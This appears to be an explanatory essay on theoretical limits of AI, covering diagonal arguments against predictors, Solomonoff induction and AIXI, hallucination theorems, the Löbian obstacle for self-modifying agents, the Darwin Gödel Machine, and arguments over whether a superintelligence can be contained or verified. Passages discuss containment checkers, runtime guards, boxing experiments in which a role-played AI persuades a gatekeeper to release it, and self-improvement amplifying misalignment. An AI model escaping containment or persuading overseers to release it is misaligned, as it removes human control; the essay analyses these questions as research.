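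Some arguments that artificial general intelligence is impossible do not rely on undecidability. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system. They do not claim that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had the model. They also argue that a program trained on past data is not guaranteed to succeed if the process that generates the data keeps changing. That is true, but people have no such guarantee either, and a machine may not need a model of a whole human being to do what humans do. They attribute AI's high test scores partly to answers that leaked into the training data. Leaks cannot explain OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem with an external force, because there was no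 earlier solution to leak.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Turing's method does lead to some real limits on learning. Suppose a predictor p is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and always returns a guess, 0 or 1, for the next bit. This program prints a sequence that p always gets wrong:

```
define nemesis():
    seen = empty list
    repeat forever:
        bit = 1 - p(seen)
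        print bit
        add bit to the end of seen
```

If p predicts that each bit will repeat the one before, and starts by predicting 0, its `nemesis` prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. A predictor that predicts alternating bits would soon get every bit of that sequence right, but it would get every bit of its own `nemesis`'s output wrong, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

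Guessing at random does not help a predictor much. A program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 0 or 1 and print the less likely bit, so the predictor does hardly better than a coin flip.

As with halting, the order of the quantifiers matters. For every computable sequence, some predictor gets every bit right by running the program that generates the sequence. The difficulty is finding one predictor that works for all computable sequences.

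### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

To work out how much a single predictor can learn, we need to measure the complexity of sequences. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it for ever. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that interprets one language in the other.

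Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so they can print fewer than one in 1,000 of the 2ⁿ strings of length n.

No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, a program could use it to go through all the strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, but no program that short can print such a string.

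Gregory Chaitin turned this contradiction into an incompleteness theorem in the early 1970s. Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and consider:

```
define find_complex(L):
    search the proofs of T in order of length
    if one proves "x has complexity greater than L" for some string x:
        print x and stop
```

Writing a large number L into the program takes only slightly more than log₂ L bits, so if L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits. If the search succeeded, the program would print x, so x would have complexity below L. T could then prove that the program prints x, which would contradict its theorem that x has complexity greater than L and make T inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent and L is large enough, T cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L, although all but finitely many strings do.

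Chaitin's theorem does not stop anyone from finding patterns. If a string has a short program, running that program confirms it. But T cannot prove that a string has no short program. The records people collect are not typical strings, so the fact that almost all strings are incompressible does not support Raye's suggestion that much of history, turbulence and ecology is too. Ordinary English text, for example, shrinks to less than half its size in common compression software. And if a long record did have no short description, T could not prove it.

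### How complex does a powerful predictor have to be?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg studied predictors with unlimited time, memory and data. He said that a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

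The proof uses `nemesis`. Suppose a predictor p has complexity k and learns every sequence of complexity at most n. `nemesis` consists of p and a few fixed lines, so the sequence it generates has complexity at most k + c, where c is the same for every predictor. Since p never learns this sequence, the sequence must have complexity greater than n. So k + c > n, and therefore k > n − c.

A predictor can be simpler than a sequence it learns. For example, a simple predictor that looks for repeating blocks will eventually learn a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever. A predictor needs to be complex only if it must learn *all* the sequences up to some complexity.

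Predictors of roughly the minimum complexity exist. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print infinite sequences. A predictor with h built in can run all programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed enough bits, and then predict using one whose output matches the sequence so far. After enough bits, only programs that print the right sequence still match. But no algorithm can calculate h for every n. h plays the same role as the informant's count of halting programs described earlier.

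Legg also proved that for any consistent formal theory there is a number m such that, when n is greater than m, the theory cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. His argument is similar to Chaitin's. If there were such a proof, a short program could search for it and print the predictor it describes. The predictor would then have low complexity, but Legg's first theorem requires it to have high complexity.

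Legg estimated that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and programming language. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, so the limit arises for quite small programs. But the limit concerns proofs about predictors, and people can build and test a predictor without proving what it will learn. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, as most work on large AI models already is.

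The sequences behind these theorems are also very slow to compute. Legg described a simple predictor that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. A sequence can defeat this predictor only if every program that computes it needs at least 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit, for infinitely many values of n. At n = 300, that is more steps than any computer could carry out in the lifetime of the universe so far. The predictor is also too slow to be practical. For sequences that people could ever observe, the obstacle is therefore the time needed to find the pattern, not undecidability.

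### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a method that learns every computable sequence. It gives each program of length k a weight of 1/2ᵏ, with the programs encoded so that all the weights add up to at most 1. At each point, it keeps only the programs whose output begins with the bits seen so far, and guesses whichever next bit has the greater total weight among those programs.

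If a program of k bits generates the sequence, this method makes at most k mistakes. That program is never eliminated, so the remaining weight never falls below 1/2ᵏ. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the correct bit had no more weight than those that predicted the other. The weight starts at 1 or less, so it can halve at most k times.

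No machine can carry out this method. Calculating the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print another bit, which is a form of the halting problem. The same conclusion also follows from the diagonal argument. If the method were computable, its `nemesis` would be a computable sequence that it always got wrong, but it makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence.

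Marcus Hutter extended the idea to AIXI, an ideal agent that acts as well as predicts. AIXI receives observations and rewards, considers every computable world that could have produced them, and gives simpler worlds more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the period it plans for. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable worlds, again giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure.

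In that sense intelligence has a ceiling, but no machine can reach it or even calculate its own score. Genewein and colleagues explain that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, although the crudest need rapidly growing resources for each small gain. They place human-level AI and superintelligence on the same scale, below AIXI. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text is a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method, but they do not consider this a conclusive argument that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

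AIXI is best only on average. A specialised program may beat it on a particular set of tasks, and the weights it gives to possible worlds depend on the choice of programming language. AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI, though researchers have proposed extensions that can. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that it makes no sense to call a system generally intelligent without specifying a distribution of tasks and a budget of resources. If so, the limit on capability depends on which tasks people care about, but this doesn't prevent people from building better systems for those tasks.

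### Is hallucination inevitable?

Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonalisation to argue that no amount of training can eliminate this. The paper assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a computable function f. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, the model answers some question differently from f.

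To construct a case where a model fails, Xu and colleagues list all possible questions and choose the "correct" answer to each so that it differs from the model's answer at every stage of training up to that point in the list. For example, the answer to question 1,000 differs from everything the model would say after training on up to 1,000 examples. At any stage of training, the model is therefore wrong about every question from some point in the list on, so it makes infinitely many mistakes.

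This argument uses the same construction as `nemesis`, with questions instead of bits. It defines the true answers by a function built to differ from one model's answers, and a user who asks whether a shark is a fish is not asking about that function. Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real one, hallucination is inevitable in reality too. But showing that a model fails on some computable function does not show that it fails on a question anyone wants answered.

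They do consider models that say "I don't know". A model that never answers never hallucinates, but they write that a model will hallucinate in some formal world if it answers even one question outside its training data. A model could use a reliable calculator to answer sums and decline all other questions. It would hallucinate only in formal worlds where the answer counted as "correct" for some sum is arithmetically wrong.

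Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem does not apply to models that get information about f from databases or other tools as well as from examples. Some of their other examples involve a lack of time. A model with limited time cannot list all 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet when n is large, but it can truthfully say that the list is too long.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthened the negative result by proving that there is a single set of correct answers on which every computable model makes infinitely many mistakes. They also proved that, with enough correct training data, the *probability* of a mistake can still be made as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question.

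Both results can be true because an infinite set of questions can be extremely rare. If each extra character makes a question half as likely, there are infinitely many questions longer than 100 characters, but their total probability is about 1 in 10³⁰. Suzuki and colleagues also count "ZFC can neither prove nor disprove it" as a correct answer to whether the continuum hypothesis is true, so an independent statement need not force a model to hallucinate.

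Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises the answers in its training data and returns an empty answer to everything else. The program needs an enormous amount of data, since 26 letters and a space already give about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They also show that no method can do much better without some assumption about what the correct answers are like. Their theorem shows that diagonalisation cannot explain the errors people see, which must come from the data, the training method or a lack of computing time. It does not show how to build a reliable model.

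### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, allow a system to answer "don't know" and still find a task on which a person can outdo it. They use these definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct.
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- It is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance of a task, the system has some chance of solving that instance too.

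They prove that no system can be all three. One of their tasks is to determine whether a program halts on every input. If a system A attempts this task, is accurate and always finishes, it will answer "don't know" when given a version of `contrary`, and that program then stops. In this case nobody needs to trust A, because anyone can run the program and watch it stop.

The full proof uses a program that takes infinitely many different inputs, so nobody can check it by running it on all of them:

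```
define rebel(p, t):
    if t is a full record of A examining p and answering "always halts":
        run p on the input (p, t)
        return "not " followed by the output
    else:
        return "no"
```

If A is accurate, every program it approves halts on every input, so the inner run always ends and `rebel` always halts. But suppose A approved `rebel`, and let t be the record of A examining it. When run on its own text and t, `rebel` would have to return "not " followed by its own output, which is impossible for any finite output. It would therefore run forever, and A would be wrong. So an accurate A never approves `rebel`, even though a person who trusts A has a short proof that it always halts.

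The theorem also has a version for finite problems. Suppose we set a time limit of T steps and write a program that asks A whether the program will halt within that limit. The program stops if A answers "no" and loops forever otherwise. A person who trusts A can reason that if the program stopped in time, A must have answered "no" and been wrong. Since A is never wrong, the program doesn't stop in time. But if A answered "no" much before the limit, the program would stop in time and make that answer wrong. A must therefore say "don't know" unless it takes nearly T steps. By trusting A, the person gets a result that A could get only by a very long computation.

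Both proofs assume that A is accurate. Without that assumption, the person can prove only that `rebel` always halts if A is accurate, and A can prove that too. Lucas's argument lacked the assumption of accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show that people can outdo every AI system, and they make the assumption part of the theorem by defining trust.

But under this definition, oddly, A can stop being human-level without any change to its program or answers. Suppose A is accurate and can solve everything anyone can prove, and nobody has yet assumed it is accurate. A is then human-level. If someone later assumes it is accurate, they can prove that `rebel` halts, and A is no longer human-level.

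The definition of human-level is also demanding. A single failure disqualifies a system, even if it solves every open problem in mathematics. Most people would fail too, because other people can prove things that they can't. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that if a new version of A is trained to handle `rebel`, there will be another `rebel` for that version.

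The theorem also assumes that A is never wrong. If A can make mistakes, it could approve its own `rebel` and still be right about almost every other program. People's proof that `rebel` halts would then fail, because it relies on the same assumption. They might still have good evidence that A is nearly always right, but that would give them only a well-supported guess about `rebel`, which a machine can make too.

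Panigrahy and Sharan try to relax this requirement. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with some probability above zero, the program's actual probability of halting is within 0.25 of that probability, and similarly for "does not halt". They prove that every calibrated system that always finishes must answer "don't know" about some program that halts with probability at least 0.99. But their condition applies to each program separately, whereas weather forecasters count as calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance, even if some individual forecasts are badly wrong. A system that is right about nearly all programs but badly wrong about a few would fail Panigrahy and Sharan's condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

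Another AI system that assumes A is accurate can give the same proof that `rebel` halts, so the person's advantage does not depend on being human. Two machines could each solve a problem that the other cannot. The simplest version of the argument also applies to people. Suppose a program asks a mathematician whether it will halt, loops forever if she says yes, and halts if she says anything else. If she is never wrong, she cannot say yes. A machine that assumes she is never wrong can therefore prove that the program halts, as long as she gives some reply.

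## Can a reasoner verify itself or its successor?

If an AI system can rewrite its own program, a mistake in one version may affect every later decision, including decisions about further rewrites. A cautious system might therefore require a proof that the next version's conclusions will be correct. But the next version should reason at least as well as the present one, so the system would have to verify reasoning as strong as its own. Gödel's second theorem suggests this is difficult, because a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows exactly how little a theory can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

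### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory with enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem, and let P be any sentence. Löb's theorem is that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T proves P.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T already proves P. The sentence claims only that T can be trusted about P, but by the time T can prove it, it adds nothing. For example, PA cannot prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless PA proves the conjecture.

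Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and let T* be T with the extra axiom that P is false. Then T* proves that T does not prove P. T* also proves that if T* were inconsistent, T could prove P by contradiction. T* therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that assuming P is false leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves P.

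Löb's theorem also applies to a sentence H that is true exactly when T proves it, the opposite of a Gödel sentence. T proves "if T proves H, then H is true", because that is half of H's definition. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves H, so H is true.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied what this means for machines that build other machines. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The difficulty arises for an agent that acts only on proof:

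```
define agent(T):
    search the proofs of T for one that shows some action b is safe
    if the search finds one, do b
```

Suppose one possible action is to build `agent(S)`, which follows the same rule with a theory S. `agent(T)` cannot check all the new agent's actions in advance, because the new agent is worth building only if it can work out things that its builder has not. `agent(T)` therefore needs a general argument. The new agent takes an action b only if S proves that b is safe, so building it is safe if every action that S proves safe really is safe.

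If S is the same theory as T, then T must prove, for every action b, "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action b is safe. A theory that could justify approving an agent like this one would therefore justify approving every action, including the dangerous ones, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

`agent(T)` can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true, so `agent(ZFC)` can build `agent(PA)`. But `agent(PA)` cannot build another `agent(PA)`, and its successors must use an even weaker theory.

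Suppose "b is safe" means that an exact simulation of b's consequences never reaches an accident. This is a never-halts statement, and a consistent theory with basic arithmetic never proves a false one. To build `agent(S)`, `agent(T)` therefore only has to prove that S is consistent. The debate over Lucas's argument produced a suitable sequence of theories, in which T₀ is PA and each later theory adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. `agent(T₅)` can build `agent(T₄)`, and so on down to `agent(T₀)`, which ends the chain after five successors.

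The first agent could start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which allows for a million generations. Anyone who is confident that PA is sound has equally good grounds for trusting T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. A successor with a weaker theory may still be more capable in practice, because it can be faster and better at finding proofs. But each generation has to give up an axiom that its predecessor had good reason to accept.

### Proposed repairs

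Benya Fallenstein showed in 2013 that the sequence can be infinite. In one such sequence, Uₙ is PA with the extra axiom "if none of the first n texts is a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are consistent too, and PA can confirm the condition for any particular n by checking the first n texts, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. However, each theory is weaker than the one before it, and the method covers only goals that amount to statements that a program never halts.

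Another repair limits what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. The first agent can then check each proof line by line, without having to trust the successor in general. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean keeping some parts of the code fixed and changing only the rest. The drawback is that every action has to go through the fixed part, which never improves.

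A third approach changes the logic. The usual proof of Löb's theorem needs a self-referential sentence and three assumptions about a reasoner's self-knowledge: that it can tell what it believes, that it knows it can, and that it knows it believes whatever follows directly from its other beliefs. Chalmers used the same assumptions against Penrose.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements. Any replacement has to restrict self-reference or give up one of the assumptions that lead to the inconsistency. Provability in PA or ZFC satisfies all of these assumptions, so an agent can give one up only if its beliefs are not simply the theorems of such a theory.

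Agents can also settle for probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can consider its future conclusions very likely to be right without having to accept any particular conclusion now.

An agent that avoids the obstacle may still not trust its successors, and Demski and colleagues needed strong assumptions to show that it would. They first considered an agent that chooses its entire plan at once, for every situation it might meet. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. If results depend only on behaviour, the agent has no reason to prefer the plan with self-modification. But this agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision.

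An agent that decides one step at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it picks red, and it would have done better to rewrite itself in advance to pick green. Demski and colleagues can prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself if they assume that these coordination problems don't arise. They concede that the agent's trust in itself then rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

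### The Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving machine that relies on proof. Its program, described in *Gödel Machines*, includes axioms about its hardware, its own initial code and a measure of success called utility. One part of the program works on the machine's task while another searches for a proof that some rewrite of the program would be useful. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may change any part of the program, including the proof search.

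Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that the machine does not get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. Before it rewrites itself, the machine must prove that doing so now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for alternatives. But if its axioms describe the world wrongly, a rewrite that is optimal under them may be harmful.

The machine can make only improvements whose usefulness it can prove. Some of these do not involve the Löbian obstacle. To approve a faster sorting routine, for example, the machine can prove that the new routine always gives the same output as the old one and finishes sooner. It doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. The obstacle arises when a new proof searcher would make different decisions, and the only argument for those decisions is that whatever the new searcher proves will be true.

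In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber argues that if no rewrite is provably useful, people will not find one either. That is true only if people must also prove, from the same axioms, that a rewrite is useful. A programmer can instead try a change, measure the result, and keep the change if it helps.

### Testing in place of proof

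For most changes to a modern AI system, proof is out of reach for a more ordinary reason: nobody has axioms from which to derive the effects. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for an AI coding agent, which may help one language model and hinder another. The system it describes therefore uses experiments instead of proofs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files through two separate tools. The agent reads records of its attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes a change to its own program and writes the new code. The system then tests the new agent on similar tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Any agent in the archive can be the next parent, but the system favours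 those with high scores and few offspring.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test that involves fixing problems in existing software, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included viewing files a few lines at a time, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system had not used during the run. With it, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%.

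The archive helps the system tolerate mistakes. Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a change lowered the score, but later changes more than made up for it. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest version, a bad change made later improvements harder. Progress also slowed early when the original agent made all the changes, which is evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents.

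This self-improvement was limited, because the language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same. The tests were also noisy, because an agent that can solve 40% of such tasks will often score six percentage points too high or too low on a sample of 60. Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

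### Logical induction

Experiments provide evidence about how a program behaves, but a reasoner may also want to estimate how likely an unproved mathematical statement is to be true. Ordinary probability theory does not help, because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows. Someone certain of the axioms of arithmetic would have to be certain of all their theorems, including those nobody has proved.

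*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) presents an algorithm that gives every sentence of a formal theory a probability and revises it each day. The probabilities act as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. Traders in this market are fast programs that look for mistakes in the prices. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both and make a guaranteed profit of 10 cents without knowing which is true.

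The algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all of them, limits how much each can lose, and combines their trades into one large order. Traders further down the list count for less.
2. It finds prices at which this combined order can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

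The combined order can never gain more than $1 in total, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined order would too, since the other traders' losses are limited. Suitable prices always exist because the traders must respond gradually to price changes. Suppose we raise the price of whatever the combined order buys and lower the price of whatever it sells. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged.

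Garrabrant and colleagues call any method that resists such traders a *logical inductor*. They prove that if a logical inductor has no quick way to calculate a distant digit of π, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the digit being 7. They also consider a logical inductor that learns from the theorems of PA. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability for the statement "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes that statement.

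A logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. Its probability for a statement, conditional on its later considering that statement more than 95% likely, will be at least about 95%. This resembles the principle that Löb's theorem rules out for formal theories, but it holds only approximately and in the long run. The inductor can also handle sentences about itself, such as "on day n, this sentence will have a probability below 80%". A probability below 80% would make this sentence true, and one above 80% would make it false. As n increases, the inductor's probability gets so close to 80% that no fast trader can reliably tell whether it will be above or below.

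Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". The algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search and cannot focus on a question that someone needs answered. No algorithm can calculate how long a logical inductor needs to recognise each theorem, for the same reason that none can calculate the length of a theorem's shortest proof.

### How much does a chance of error matter?

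The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that refuse to act without proof. People do not require proof when they adopt a new method or train a successor, and developers judge current AI systems by tests. Löb's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect evidence-based self-improvement to stall.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proof offers no real advantage outside pure mathematics, because an agent's proofs about the world depend on assumptions about its observations and the reliability of its memory, and so are no more certain than a statistical estimate. This is a good objection to demanding certainty about a successor's effects on the world. It is weaker against narrower claims, such as that two programs always give the same output, where the main physical assumption is that the hardware works.

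The case for proof is stronger when a system rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of causing a permanent, serious fault, the chance of avoiding one is about 37% after 100 rewrites and 0.004% after 1,000. Testing cannot easily show that the risk per rewrite is small enough for a very long series. Being 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in a billion cases requires about three billion independent trials without a fault.

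But the calculation assumes that nobody can repair a fault. The Darwin Gödel Machine recovered from bad changes because its tests exposed them and its archive still held the earlier versions. A fault the tests do not measure is more dangerous, because every later version can inherit it without scoring lower. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations, widening the gap between what a system does and what people intend. The risk would be greater if each version also chose the tests for the next.

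The obstacle may therefore matter more when more of the system changes. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests that it is important for a system that repeatedly rewrites itself until it becomes superintelligent, but that safety may be easier to establish if the learning procedure stays fixed. A proof would also help only if someone could state exactly what each successor must preserve. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent that cannot write out its goals in full detail will find it hard to guarantee that a more intelligent successor will pursue them.

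## Do the theorems show that a superintelligence cannot be contained or verified?

An AI system that cannot prove its successor safe could leave the checking to people or to a separate program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can check whether a superintelligence is safe, and concluded that total containment is impossible in principle.

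Suppose that a routine `harm(R, D)` always finishes and correctly answers whether program R would harm people if it ran on input D. Take any program T and input I, and consider:

```
define halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

Here `harm_humans` is some specific harmful action that takes a finite time. Running T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. So `halt_harm` does harm exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with the routine `harm` could therefore solve the halting problem, which means that no such routine exists.

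The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on the program being intelligent, since `halt_harm` is only two lines long. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence by assuming that such a system must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it has some way of harming people. They also argue that we might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, because whether a machine is superintelligent is also undecidable.

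The press coverage was less careful than the paper. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, called control "fundamentally impossible", and The Next Web repeated this in *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021). According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca thought that AI with merely human abilities would also be impossible to control fully. He added that if such AI never arrives, the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise".

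### What counts as containment

Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that a perfect box exists, and ask whether experts could test a superintelligence inside it and establish that it was safe to release. The paper's title suggests that a superintelligence could break out of any box, but the proof doesn't address that claim.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Never switching the machine on would prevent all harm, but it would also stop the machine from acting when there is no reason to predict harm. The theorem therefore rules out a checker that makes no errors of either kind on any program. It allows a checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best we can hope for is a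 small but positive error rate, and with this kind of checker, every error can be the rejection of a harmless program.

Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, said in the press release that a containment algorithm might stop working without anyone knowing whether it was still analysing the threat. A time limit solves this problem. If the algorithm has not approved a program within, say, a day, the developers don't run it.

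It is a separate question whether any useful superintelligence would pass such a check. The theorem does not answer it.

### Developers choose the program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that developers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have verified much larger programs. They can also write programs to be easier to verify.

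Alfonseca and colleagues compare the containment problem to the Busy Beaver. They note that about 40 five-state machines had still not been analysed successfully, and argue that a superintelligence must be harder to analyse than machines this small. But finding a Busy Beaver number requires an answer for every machine of a given size, including the hardest to analyse, whereas developers need an answer for only one system and can redesign it if they can't get one.

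The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program was meant to close this gap. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that solving real problems doesn't require running them. People can carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they choose what to work on for reasons, so this ability does not make them unpredictable in principle.

A stronger reply is that a system can run any program and still be verifiable. The assumption is a problem for a system that runs whatever program it finds in its input and then does harm, because no algorithm can tell which inputs are dangerous. But an operating system also runs whatever programs its users choose. In 2011 the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system core, proved that a program running on it cannot change memory without permission. Their proof covers every program that anyone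 might run on seL4, even if nobody can tell whether the program will halt. If we replace `harm_humans` with "overwrite another user's memory", the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues would imply that nobody could verify seL4.

Operating systems achieve this by enforcing limits instead of predicting behaviour. The same approach works on the program in the proof:

```
define guard(R, D):
    repeat up to a million times:
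        if R's next step is harm_humans(), stop
        otherwise carry out R's next step
```

Under this guard, `halt_harm` never harms anyone, whether or not T halts. The guard only has to detect a forbidden action when R is about to take it, and stop R when its time runs out, so it doesn't need to predict what R will do. Real harm is much harder to detect than a call to a named routine, but that difficulty is unrelated to the halting problem.

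### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues base their claim about recognising superintelligence on Rice's theorem. They say the theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, but they leave out the condition that the property must depend only on what a program computes.

Fox argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that intelligence probably fails this condition. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would think it less intelligent, even if the answers were the same. Containment may fail it too. Two programs could give the same harmless answer, even though one of them first wrote a secret into its memory, where someone could read it, and then erased it.

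Fox concludes that no one has proved whether these properties are undecidable. That is a fair criticism of the appeal to Rice's theorem, but properties the theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable, such as whether a program ever reaches line 50. The proof about harm also doesn't need Rice's theorem, because it is a direct reduction from the halting problem.

The halting problem also reduces directly to recognising superintelligence, if the definition requires good answers to questions of every length within a generous time limit. If some program S meets this definition, then for any program p and input x we can write a new program that receives a question of n characters and first runs p on x for n steps. If p halts within those steps, the new program returns nonsense. Otherwise it gives S's answer. The new program is almost as fast as S, and it is superintelligent exactly when p never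 halts on x. So no algorithm can recognise superintelligence in this sense.

People are more likely to use a finite test, such as Google DeepMind's comparison with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Anyone with enough resources can run the test and see whether a system passes, although passing would not guarantee good performance on other tasks.

Fox suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because of experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and tried to persuade a gatekeeper to release him, succeeding in three out of five. This is evidence that people are a weak point in any box, but it has no bearing on whether an algorithm could decide containment. Fox also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says "we would be toast" if we had to control a superintelligent machine that someone handed to us, but whose point is that we can choose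 what to build.

### Systems that halt by design

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can check an arbitrary AI system. They propose building systems from components that developers have already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. They also want every system to halt within a fixed number of steps.

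Their simplest design puts a filter around a model M. It needs a program, `judge`, that decides whether an output is acceptable as a response to a given input:

```
define filtered(input):
    output = M(input)
    if judge(input, output) is "yes": return output
    else: return a default answer that the judge accepts
```

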